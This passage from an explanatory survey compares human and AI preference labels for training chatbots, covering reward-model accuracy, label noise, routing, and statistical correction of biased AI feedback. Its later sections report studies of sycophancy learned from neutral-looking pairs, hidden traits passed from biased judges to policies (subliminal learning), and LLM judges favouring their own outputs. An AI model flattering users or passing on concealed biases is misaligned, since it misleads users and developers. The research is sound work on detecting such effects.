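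The developers added variation by using 13 simulated annotators instead of one and by flipping some labels at random. Over-optimisation was strongest with both, but it also seemed to appear with random flips alone. Flipping labels makes a consistent labeller's choice probabilities less extreme. For example, if a labeller always chooses the same response to a pair, flipping a quarter of its labels lowers the probability of that choice from 100% to 75%. The result with flips alone suggests that these probabilities mattered more than which annotators' labels went together.

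The flips also lowered the simulator's agreement with the human majority. A developer who chose between the two simulators by agreement would have picked plain GPT-4, which misrepresented the effects of training. *AlpacaFarm* is some of the most direct evidence that matching people's majority answers is not enough to reproduce the effects of training on their labels. But the simulator with added variation was good enough for comparing training methods, which it ranked in the same order as human labels did.

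### Results that change during training

Two sources can look interchangeable for part of a training run and then diverge. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. The human label for each pair of movements was the majority vote of 50 people. The synthetic label always favoured the movement that scored higher on the task's built-in reward function. The policies received 100 labelled pairs in each of ten rounds, and the last round came after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

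In the table, a score of 1 means that the policy did as well as one trained directly on the built-in reward.

| Task | Up to the last round: human labels | Up to the last round: synthetic labels | Afterwards: human labels | Afterwards: synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The difference between the two sources depended on when it was measured. There was almost no difference at 190,000 steps, but after the first round, when both sources had labelled the same pairs, human labels had an advantage on all three tasks, such as 0.87 against 0.69 for walking. After that, each policy generated its own pairs, so the sources were labelling different movements. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to compare movements once most of them are close to the goal.

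The evaluation may also explain part of the gap. The score uses the same built-in reward function that produced the synthetic labels, so it favours policies trained on them. The policy trained to "walk" from human labels ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. Its score doesn't show whether people made a mistake or were content with a run.

Agreement between the labels did not reliably predict the final gap in scores. People and the synthetic labeller agreed most often on walking, but the gap was smallest for running.

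This experiment comes closest to including a same-source control. Each condition had ten runs, and each human-label run used a different random sample of 100 of the 173 to 200 usable pairs from a round. However, any two of these samples would share about half their pairs, with the same majority labels. Variation between the runs therefore understates how much policies would vary if new people labelled the pairs. The synthetic labeller was also not a language model, so the gap sizes may not carry over to chatbots.

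### The choice of baseline and judge

Many experiments support AI labels by showing that training on them improves a starting model. This is weak evidence if the starting model is easy to improve. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines a common recipe in which a model first imitates answers written by GPT-3.5 and then learns from GPT-4's preferences. The second step often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, but imitating GPT-4's answers, with no preference labels, worked as well or better. Most of the gain came from using a stronger model in the second step than in the first.

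The study had no human-label condition, so it doesn't compare sources directly, but it affects how to read results such as those in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. If almost any competent feedback would improve a weak starting model, similar gains from human and AI labels don't show that the labels are similar. The direct comparison between the two trained policies is more informative.

Sharma and colleagues also used the same model as labeller and judge. This suited their purpose because it favoured AI feedback, and imitation still matched it. In a comparison between human and AI labels, the same choice would bias the result towards the AI labels. The fairest option is to have both sources judge both policies. If each source prefers the policy trained on its own labels, the sources differ in a way that training has preserved.

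Even an unbiased judge can rate two policies equally when they behave differently. In experiments by He and colleagues, a policy trained with DPO on AI preferences beat the reference answers on helpfulness 90% of the time, and one trained with reinforcement learning on AI scores did so 88% of the time. But the first policy's answers averaged 654 characters and the second's 379. A win rate can also miss traits that an AI labeller passes on without affecting answer quality.

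### Models trained on different groups' ratings

The same design can compare groups of people. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini.

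| Groups compared | Outcome | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the difference between women's and men's ratings was about one-seventh of that. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, and the political and ethnic differences were more than half of that. If these estimates are right, changing who rates the responses could add or remove a large part of the benefit of training.

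The p-values overstate the evidence for a difference between the groups. The seven models in each condition had different architectures but learned from the same ratings, so they show that the difference doesn't depend on one architecture, but not that it would recur with another sample of women and men. Each response had only about three raters, so the groups will often have rated different responses, which may account for some of the difference. Training on two random samples of women would show how large a difference can arise from the choice of raters and the responses they rated.

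Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge also makes the results harder to interpret. Conservatives rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black raters rated them higher than White raters did. GPT-4o-mini then gave lower scores to the models trained on the more generous groups' ratings. This may be because generous ratings distinguish less between good and bad responses, or because GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal and White raters. Having members of each group judge the models would help separate these explanations.

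Ali and colleagues also tested whether training on one quality affected the other. They found no significant effects, with p-values from 0.50 to 0.88, and concluded that there were no unintended changes. They would have needed an equivalence test to support that conclusion.

How the ratings were combined mattered more than whether they came from women or men. Training on every toxicity rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority rating for each response lowered it by 0.158. The extra data from keeping every rating can't fully explain this difference, because averaging the ratings for each response lowered toxicity by 0.229 with no more data than the majority vote. Training only on responses where all raters agreed lowered it by just 0.039, but raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so that condition had little data. A comparison between sources should therefore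 combine the labels from both in the same way.

### Why reward-model accuracy is a weak endpoint

Training and evaluating many policies is expensive, so developers often stop at the reward model and measure its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, relying on that accuracy would have led to the wrong conclusion on all three tasks.

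| Task | Reward-model accuracy, human labels | Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Even |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | Nearly even |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI-trained policy more harmless |

The reward models trained on human labels had an advantage in this test because the test labels came from the same data sets. Accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of two reward models trained on AI labels. The one trained on labels from a short prompt had an accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. But people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the second reward model 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model should ultimately be tested by training a policy with it and having people evaluate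 the result.

There are two general reasons why equally accurate reward models can produce different policies. The first is that accuracy depends on the pairs in the test, while the policy can move towards responses that are rare in those pairs. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's responses are of a strange kind that people dislike, and that a reward model mistakenly scores them 5 points above all others. If the test pairs come from the starting model, only about 2% contain such a response, so the mistake can lower accuracy by at most 2 points. With β = 1, however, the best policy multiplies the probability of these responses by e⁵, or about 148, relative to the rest. They then make up

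0.01 × 148 / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) = 60%

of its output. A reward model with a different 2% of errors, all of them small, would have the same accuracy and do almost no harm.

The second reason is that accuracy measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start. One reward model scores the better response 2 points higher, and another scores it 0.2 points higher. Both models rank the pair correctly, but with β = 1, the best policy gives the better response 88% of the time under the first model and 55% under the second.

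The size of the score difference also affects how fast the policy learns. If p is the current probability of the better response, and the policy controls it through its log-odds, the average reward rises at a rate of

p(1 − p) × (difference in scores)

as the log-odds increase. The second reward model therefore gives a learning signal one-tenth as strong. A developer could compensate by changing β and the learning rate if every difference were ten times smaller. But a label source may give clear differences on some prompts and tiny ones on others, and no single setting can correct that. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly could then produce a worse policy, after a fixed amount of training, than one that makes a few mistakes.

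### Training on deliberately wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how reward models respond when some of their training labels are wrong. Wu took about 161,000 human preference labels from the public data set HH-RLHF and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them. The table shows the results for DeBERTa, the smaller of two models, averaged over five seeds.

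| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy hardly moved, but the model changed its preference on about one in nine test pairs. Most of the changes cancelled out because some correct preferences became wrong and some wrong ones became correct. Two models trained on the same clean labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps did not cause every change.

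Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" while the reward signal, the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses, falls by half. The signal halved at 16% wrong labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B. Wu's description is fair at 10% wrong labels but not at 30%, where DeBERTa lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

The smaller score difference is also partly correct, because a Bradley-Terry model should learn a smaller difference from such labels. If people favour a response 90% of the time, the correct score difference is 2.2. Swapping 20% of labels lowers the choice probability to 74% and the correct score difference to about 1.05. The ranking is still right, and a developer could restore much of the effect by lowering β. Random errors are therefore less harmful than one would expect from the halved signal, at least with plenty of data.

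The effect of wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong, and this result matters more for comparing sources. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels in two targeted ways. Swapping the pairs with the largest score differences left the signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest nearly destroyed it. Both sets of altered labels agreed with the originals on exactly 70% of pairs. Two label sources can therefore agree with people equally often and still produce very different reward models, even when neither favours longer responses or any other obvious feature.

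To test whether the damage affected the output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model select the response it scored highest, and scored that response with the model trained on clean labels. The gain from selection shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and it disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model's own score kept rising as it selected from more responses, so a developer tracking only that score would have seen steady improvement. Selecting from a set of responses is a milder test than full reinforcement learning, where the policy can also learn to produce responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

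Statistical tests were more sensitive to wrong labels than accuracy was. The two-sample test by Rastogi and colleagues, applied to five models per condition, distinguished a label set with 10% wrong labels from a clean one with a p-value below 0.01. McNemar's test on single models did so in 64% of comparisons. Both tests need a model trained on labels known to be clean or, in a replacement study, on labels from the original source.

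### How reliable are the human labels?

The same paper tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices. Before four of the explanations, the screen showed the response they had rejected, presented as the one they had selected. The workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between faces.

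Wu argues that preference labels therefore don't record stable preferences. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the 91% figure suggests, because each swap came after the worker had chosen, and in ordinary labelling that original choice is what enters the data set. In 34.5% of cases, the worker's explanation also fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered it without objecting to the swap. Only 21% of explanations clearly drew on the swapped response, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. The repeated questions described earlier are a better test of stability.

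Fifteen AI models took a similar test, in which the researcher calmly told each model that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some of the nine relied on seeing their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Accepting false claims matters little when an AI labeller gives one answer per pair and sees no reply, but it would matter in a system where people or other models discuss its labels with it.

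### Sending some pairs to people

A developer can use both sources through routing, which sends each pair to people or to an AI labeller depending on where human labels are likely to help most. Suppose an AI labeller matches people as often as they match each other on 70% of pairs and does much worse on the remaining 30%. Sending only that 30% to people would avoid most of the harmful differences at less than a third of the cost of labelling everything by hand. A developer could learn to predict the difficult pairs from a data set such as MultiPref, which has both crowd and expert labels.

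The AI labeller's own inconsistency is one possible signal. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to PaLM 2 in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%, so the order determined the answer on those pairs. Wu's targeted swaps suggest that close calls like these are worth labelling correctly. But people are also likely to disagree on them, so the developer may need several human labels for each.

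Inconsistency can't reveal errors that the AI labeller makes every time, such as a fixed preference for longer responses. A router that relied on inconsistency would keep sending the affected pairs to the AI labeller. The developer therefore also needs human labels on a random sample of the pairs that the router sends there.

Routing also makes the label source depend on the type of pair. If experts label the medical questions and an AI labeller does the rest, the reward model learns one standard for medicine and another for everything else. The resulting policy will differ from one trained on either source alone, though that may be what the developer wants. Combining the labels may not improve the policy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a summarisation policy trained on both human and AI labels for the same data set was no better than one trained on human labels alone.

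### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Another approach is to use AI labels for everything and estimate their bias from a smaller human sample. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. Labeller B, for example, chose the longer response 80% of the time, compared with 50% for people. If B labels 100,000 pairs, human labels on a random 1,000 of them would show that B's rate is about 30 points too high. The developer would subtract this difference from B's rate on all 100,000 pairs and get about 50%.

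Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. Let ℓ(i, label) be the DPO loss on pair i with a given label. With N AI-labelled pairs and n pairs that have both human and AI labels, the corrected loss is

(1/N) Σ ℓ(i, AI label) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓ(i, AI label) − ℓ(i, human label)].

The first sum runs over the AI-labelled pairs. The second runs over the pairs with both labels and estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss, so the formula subtracts it. The weight wᵢ corrects for differences in how the two sets of responses were generated. It is the probability that the model used for the AI-labelled set would generate both responses in the pair, divided by the same probability for the model used for the human-labelled set. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs, every weight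 is 1.

The guarantee that this works depends on several assumptions:

- The Bradley-Terry model describes human preferences, and some policy within the model's reach expresses the rewards behind them.
- Every kind of response in the AI-labelled set has a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-labelled set. Otherwise, some weights become enormous.
- The set of possible policies isn't too complex for the amount of data.
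- The same AI labeller, with the same prompt, labels both sets, and the human labels are independent and represent the preferences that the developer wants.

Under these conditions, the policy's shortfall in reward compared with the best possible policy is at most proportional to

(1/βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)],

where v measures the complexity of the policies, ν is how often AI and human labels disagree, and ε is smaller when the two sets of responses overlap less. The middle term shows the value of a good AI labeller. Halving the rate of disagreement reduces that term as much as doubling the number of human labels. Xia and colleagues also propose a second method that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model.

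### How much the correction helps

The correction removes bias on average, but it may not add much precision. When estimating how often people prefer the longer response, let ρ be the correlation between the AI label and a single human label on the same pair. If AI labels are plentiful and the developer weights them optimally, n human labels become as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels would be alone. If each source prefers the longer response half the time, ρ = 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which the two sources agree.

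| AI agreement with a single human label | ρ | Value of 1,000 human labels after adding AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1,040 |
| 64% | 0.28 | 1,090 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1,330 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 1,960 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5,260 |

Individual preference labels are noisy, so agreement is often low, near the top of the table, where AI labels add little. If the developer instead subtracts the full bias, as in the corrected loss, the estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone when agreement is below 75%. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the human labels more weight.

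In Xia and colleagues' experiments, training with the corrected loss worked much better than treating all labels as equally reliable. The table shows win rates against the starting model for movie reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

| Task | Mixed labels | Corrected labels | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
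| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker AI labeller | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first three tests, the "AI" labels were the true labels with 40% flipped at random, and the method had the true labels for 20% of the pairs. Random flips don't favour any kind of response, so these tests give little evidence about systematic bias. The last test is more realistic because it used a small Qwen model as the AI labeller, but a larger Qwen model replaced the human labellers and also judged the results.

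The experiments with this loss also don't include a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. When 40% of labels are flipped, AI and human labels agree 60% of the time. By the arithmetic above, the AI labels should then add only about 4% to the value of the human ones. That arithmetic applies to estimating a single rate, not to training, but much of the improvement may come from relying on the true labels. A developer who tries the correction should include this baseline.

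A developer can also combine routing with correction. If each pair i goes to people with a known probability qᵢ, the developer can divide that pair's correction by qᵢ, add up the results, and divide the total by the number of pairs. This keeps the estimate unbiased even though difficult pairs are more likely to be chosen, provided every pair has some chance of going to people. The developer also has to keep collecting human labels as training changes the responses.

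## Behavioural tests for differences that label comparisons miss

Two policies can tie in direct comparisons and still differ in traits nobody measured, such as how readily they give in to a mistaken user. Comparing the labels may not reveal such differences either, because a difference too small to notice on any one response pair can add up over a whole training set.

### How small differences add up

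A language model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so a label on one pair also slightly changes how the policy answers unrelated questions. Take any behaviour, and let kᵢ be how much a label for the first response on pair i raises it in the first training step. A label for the second response lowers it by the same amount. If two sources have choice probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the average difference between their effects on the behaviour is

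2 Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) kᵢ.

Differences between the sources mostly cancel if their direction has nothing to do with kᵢ, and accumulate if it does.

Suppose kᵢ is always 1 or −1. One source picks at random, and the other has a 51% chance of picking whichever response raises the behaviour.

| Pairs | Average difference in effect | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 141 |
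| 100,000 | 2,000 | 447 |

With 100,000 pairs, the difference is more than four times its random variation. Yet the average squared difference in choice probability is only 0.0001, a hundredth of what an equivalence test with a 10-point margin allows. With ten labels per pair from each source, the two-sample test would need about 3.7 million pairs to detect this difference. A researcher who knew which responses raise the behaviour could detect it with about 39,000 labels per source, but researchers rarely know this in advance. The values of kᵢ also change as the policy learns, so these figures are only a rough guide to a full training run.

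### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterwards.

In nearly half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A model trained on only these pairs gave in 35% of the time, and one trained on the same pairs with every label reversed gave in 0.6% of the time.

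Very few examples in the data set involve a user objecting, and only 11 involve a user correcting a fact. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the behaviour did not reduce it, and 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce it in full.

Reversing every label changes the data much more than replacing one competent source with another, and the effect also depended on which models wrote the responses. But an AI labeller that favoured the stronger model's responses more often than people do would probably push the policy in the same direction, even though no single choice would look sycophantic.

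### Passing on a favourite animal

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists often came to favour the same animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result, though some effects differed in size.

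Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether labels alone could have this effect. The policy and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and only the judge's prompt mentioned the animal. The procedure was as follows:

1. The policy writes five number lists for each prompt.
2. The judge calculates how likely it would be to write each list, once with a prompt telling it to love cats, for example, and once with a neutral prompt.
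3. The list whose log-likelihood rises most under the cat prompt becomes the chosen response, and the one whose log-likelihood rises least becomes the rejected response.
4. DPO trains the policy on up to 30,000 such pairs.
5. The researchers ask the policy for its favourite animal in 50 multiple-choice questions.

They also trained one policy on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control policy on pairs that the judge ranked with the neutral prompt alone. The shifts in the table are on the paper's scale, derived from normalised log-probabilities. The win rate is the share of questions on which the policy trained on the original labels gave the animal a higher probability than the policy trained on the reversed labels did.

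| Animal | Original labels, shift from control | Reversed labels, shift from control | Total difference | Win rate | Total difference after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% | 0.18 |

The labels clearly affected the preference for cats and lions but hardly affected the one for pandas. In the second round, the trained policies wrote new lists for the judge to rank. The effect weakened with DPO but grew when the researchers instead trained the policy to imitate the chosen lists. The paper's error bars match those for 50 independent questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

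The selection method also made the hidden signal unusually strong. Comparing the judge's scores under its two prompts removes nearly everything that affects both scores, and choosing the best and worst of five lists widens the remaining difference.

When the judge instead read two lists and named the one it preferred, as an ordinary AI labeller would, the results no longer followed its favourite animal. With the animal only in the judge's prompt, the win rates were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The 0% for cats is a complete separation in the wrong direction, since the policy with reversed labels favoured cats more on every question, although Magistrali and colleagues describe the results as a lack of separation that shows robustness. Both policies also favoured cats more than the control did on most questions. These results may be accidents of single training runs. If they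 aren't, ordinary verdicts can also shift unrelated preferences, but in a direction that is hard to predict.

### Paired runs under two judges

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more careful experiment with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and the judge scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

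The policies were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and they wrote lists of either invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, made to favour one animal by either its prompt or extra training. It scored each list by its own log-likelihood of writing that list.

Each training run had a partner with the same starting weights and prompts, but with a judge that favoured a different animal. For a pair of animals such as elephant and tiger, let B be the policy's average log-probability of answering "elephant" minus that of answering "tiger", over 40 questions. The measure of transfer is

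S = ½ × [(change in B under the elephant judge) − (change in B under the tiger judge)].

Many changes during training, such as learning the list format, have nothing to do with the judge's animal. These changes mostly cancel in S because they affect both runs.

Two policies, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations, which the paper calls cells. Kim and Choi excluded two cells in which the starting policy broke the list rules too often, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of runs in each of the other 46. They count transfer as established if the p-value is below 0.05 and the result passes a correction for multiple tests. Transfer was established in 18 cells, always in the judge's direction. If there were no real effect, about one of the 46 cells would reach that p-value in the judge's direction by chance. Under a stricter correction, which allows for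 any dependence between the tests, transfer is established in ten cells.

The effects were small, with S ranging from about 0.01 to 0.08 across the 18 cells. For a policy equally likely to choose either animal, that is a difference of roughly 0.5 to 4 percentage points between the paired runs.

### The four stages

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail.

| Stage | What has to happen | Result |
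|---|---|---|
| Emission | Judges that favour different animals score the same lists more differently than judges that favour the same animal | Clear in 45 of 46 cells |
| Absorption | The lists that a judge favours are ones that also push the policy towards its animal | Correlation with S of about 0.5 in 35 cells |
| Transfer | The push builds up over 80 training steps while the policy's lists change | Established in 18 cells |
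| Behaviour | The shift reaches the words that the policy would use in an answer | Sampled answers changed in two cells, but not significantly after correction |

Emission came from trivial features of the lists. Judges preferred invented words that shared letters with the name of the animal in their prompt, and each animal prompt also made the judge favour either larger or smaller numbers.

Absorption corresponds to the sum at the start of this section. If d is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list, and k is how strongly making that list more likely raises B, the first step changes S by an amount proportional to Σ d × k. A large difference between judges therefore has no effect on B if it is unrelated to k. A correlation of 0.5 explains only about a quarter of the variation in transfer. The correlation is not higher partly because k changes during training.

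Transfer also did not guarantee a change in behaviour. One cell had twice as much transfer as another, but sampled answers changed only in the cell with less. In the cell with more transfer, the shift did not reach the capitalised singular name that the policy would use to begin an answer.

To test what caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored each list with both judges and trained on

r = c + αs,

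where c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between the run's own judge and the other judge. Setting α to 1 gives the original reward. Setting it to 0 removes only the difference between the judges, and this eliminated transfer in both cells they tested (p = 0.023 and p = 0.031). The policies still changed as much as before. With α = 0, however, the paired runs have identical rewards and can differ only by chance, so the average S should be zero. The test is therefore most useful as a same-source control, which confirms that the paired design doesn't produce transfer by itself.

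Replacing each group's scores with fixed ranks did not detectably change transfer in the same two cells. This suggests that the order of the responses may be enough for transfer. Preference labels also record only an order, so they might carry the same kind of signal.

### How far the results apply

The same method also worked for less trivial traits. When the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, it established transfer at the end of training in six of 12 cells. The transfer followed the judge's preference in four of these cells and went against it in two. The choices implied by the policy's probabilities changed by at most about one percentage point.

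It is uncertain how much of this would happen in ordinary training. The policies had fewer than two billion parameters, and the reward for a list was the judge's likelihood of writing it, whereas most AI labellers give verdicts. The lists were also meaningless, so they had no differences in quality that could outweigh the hidden signal.

No cell met the criterion for transfer when the judge came from the other model family, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges, which had eight billion parameters. These results don't show that a judge from another family is safe, because a test with eight pairs of runs has 80% power only for effects about as large as the standard deviation between pairs. Pooling the cells did show that transfer was weaker across families than within them.

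Other experiments have found transfer between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number lists from teachers biased towards an animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. These students imitated the teacher's text, which carries far more information than a label. Still, using another company's model as the judge probably reduces the risk without removing it.

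### Editing one feature at a time

Before training, developers can look for some systematic differences by editing the pairs. If they change only one feature, any change in the labels must come from that feature.

| Feature | Edit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Swap the positions of the responses | None, because the texts stay the same |
| Length | Add or remove sentences that repeat earlier points | Padding may also make a response harder to read |
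| Tone | Rewrite a response to sound warmer or more confident | The rewriter may change facts by accident |
| Authorship | Change only a line that names the writer | The result applies only if labellers normally see that line |

The researcher measures how much the edit changes each source's choices, then subtracts one change from the other. Suppose that padding a response raises the probability that it is chosen from 50% to 55% among people and from 50% to 70% for an AI labeller. The two changes differ by 15 points. If each source gives one independent label to each version of 400 pairs, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. Different people should see the two versions, since someone who remembers the original may notice the edit.

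Only the 15-point difference counts against interchangeability, because replacing one source with the other would preserve any bias they share.

Changing only the stated authorship can also separate a labeller's reaction to authorship from its reaction to the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they did not know who had made them. Marking a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and marking it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had actually made it. A developer can avoid this bias by hiding authorship from the AI labeller.

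### Self-preference

AI labellers may also favour responses from their own model or model family because of how those responses are written. This bias is hard to measure because the responses may also be better. In the table, an AI judge and an independent judge score the same responses out of 10.

| | AI judge's own responses | Another model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Independent judge | 7.2 | 6.7 |

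The AI judge scores its own responses 1.0 higher than the other model's, but the independent judge also prefers them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts trusted "gold" scores from the judge's scores for its own responses, which gives 0.8 here. But the AI judge also scores the other model's responses 0.3 higher than the independent judge does. Subtracting this general leniency leaves a self-preference of 0.5. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression model to adjust for systematic differences between judges and test whether self-preference remains.

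A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior response, compared with a similarly inferior response from another model. The other model must be about as capable as the judge, so that their errors are similarly difficult.

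Excluding a labeller's own responses doesn't rule out favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that never score their own outputs but may still favour models from the same family, and cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

Before replacing human labels with an AI labeller's, a developer needs to know whether the labeller favours responses from its own model family more than people do on the same pairs. The human labels can serve as the independent reference. The risk of this favouritism is greatest when the pairs mix responses from several models. If one policy generates both responses, the labeller can't favour one because of which model it came from, though it may still favour the one closer to its own style.

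### Describing in words what a data set rewards

Editing tests require a researcher to think of a feature first. Other methods search the labels for features and describe them in words. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the procedure of constitutional AI by starting from labels and deriving written principles:

1. A language model reads individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite response.
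2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, the second, or neither.
5. The program keeps the principles whose votes match the labels most often.

The researchers check the resulting list, or constitution, by asking a language model to follow it when labelling new pairs. When they reversed the labels in the AlpacaEval data set, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one.

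Findeis and colleagues also compared two groups of annotators from different regions. One constitution favoured concise answers, while the other often favoured more detail. Each worked best for the group that supplied its labels, but the researchers had only 30 pairs from one group and 80 from the other, and held none out for testing. They also selected pairs in which one group preferred a particular model and the other group rejected a different one. The constitutions may therefore describe those models as much as the groups' tastes.

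*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, describes each difference using about four of 32 features, and a language model puts each feature into words. A regression then estimates how much each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

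The method separates what a data set can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both responses in every pair are formal, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer formality. When two sources label the same pairs, the available features are identical and only the preferences can differ, so a researcher can compare the two sources' coefficients directly.

In LMArena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, whereas in HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels that favoured unsafe answers over refusals. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss on other tests. The result is direct evidence that a small number of consistently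 chosen labels can change a reward model a great deal.

Both methods find correlations, so neither shows why annotators chose as they did. In one data set, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. The annotators were mostly centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. Editing the responses would be a better test of the cause. Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well.

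Short descriptions leave out much of what the labels contain. A model using the features found by Movva and colleagues predicted which response won with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary reward model. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) instead checks for specific personality traits that feedback data encourage, which is more convenient when the developer already has a list of traits.

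### Recovering a hidden trait

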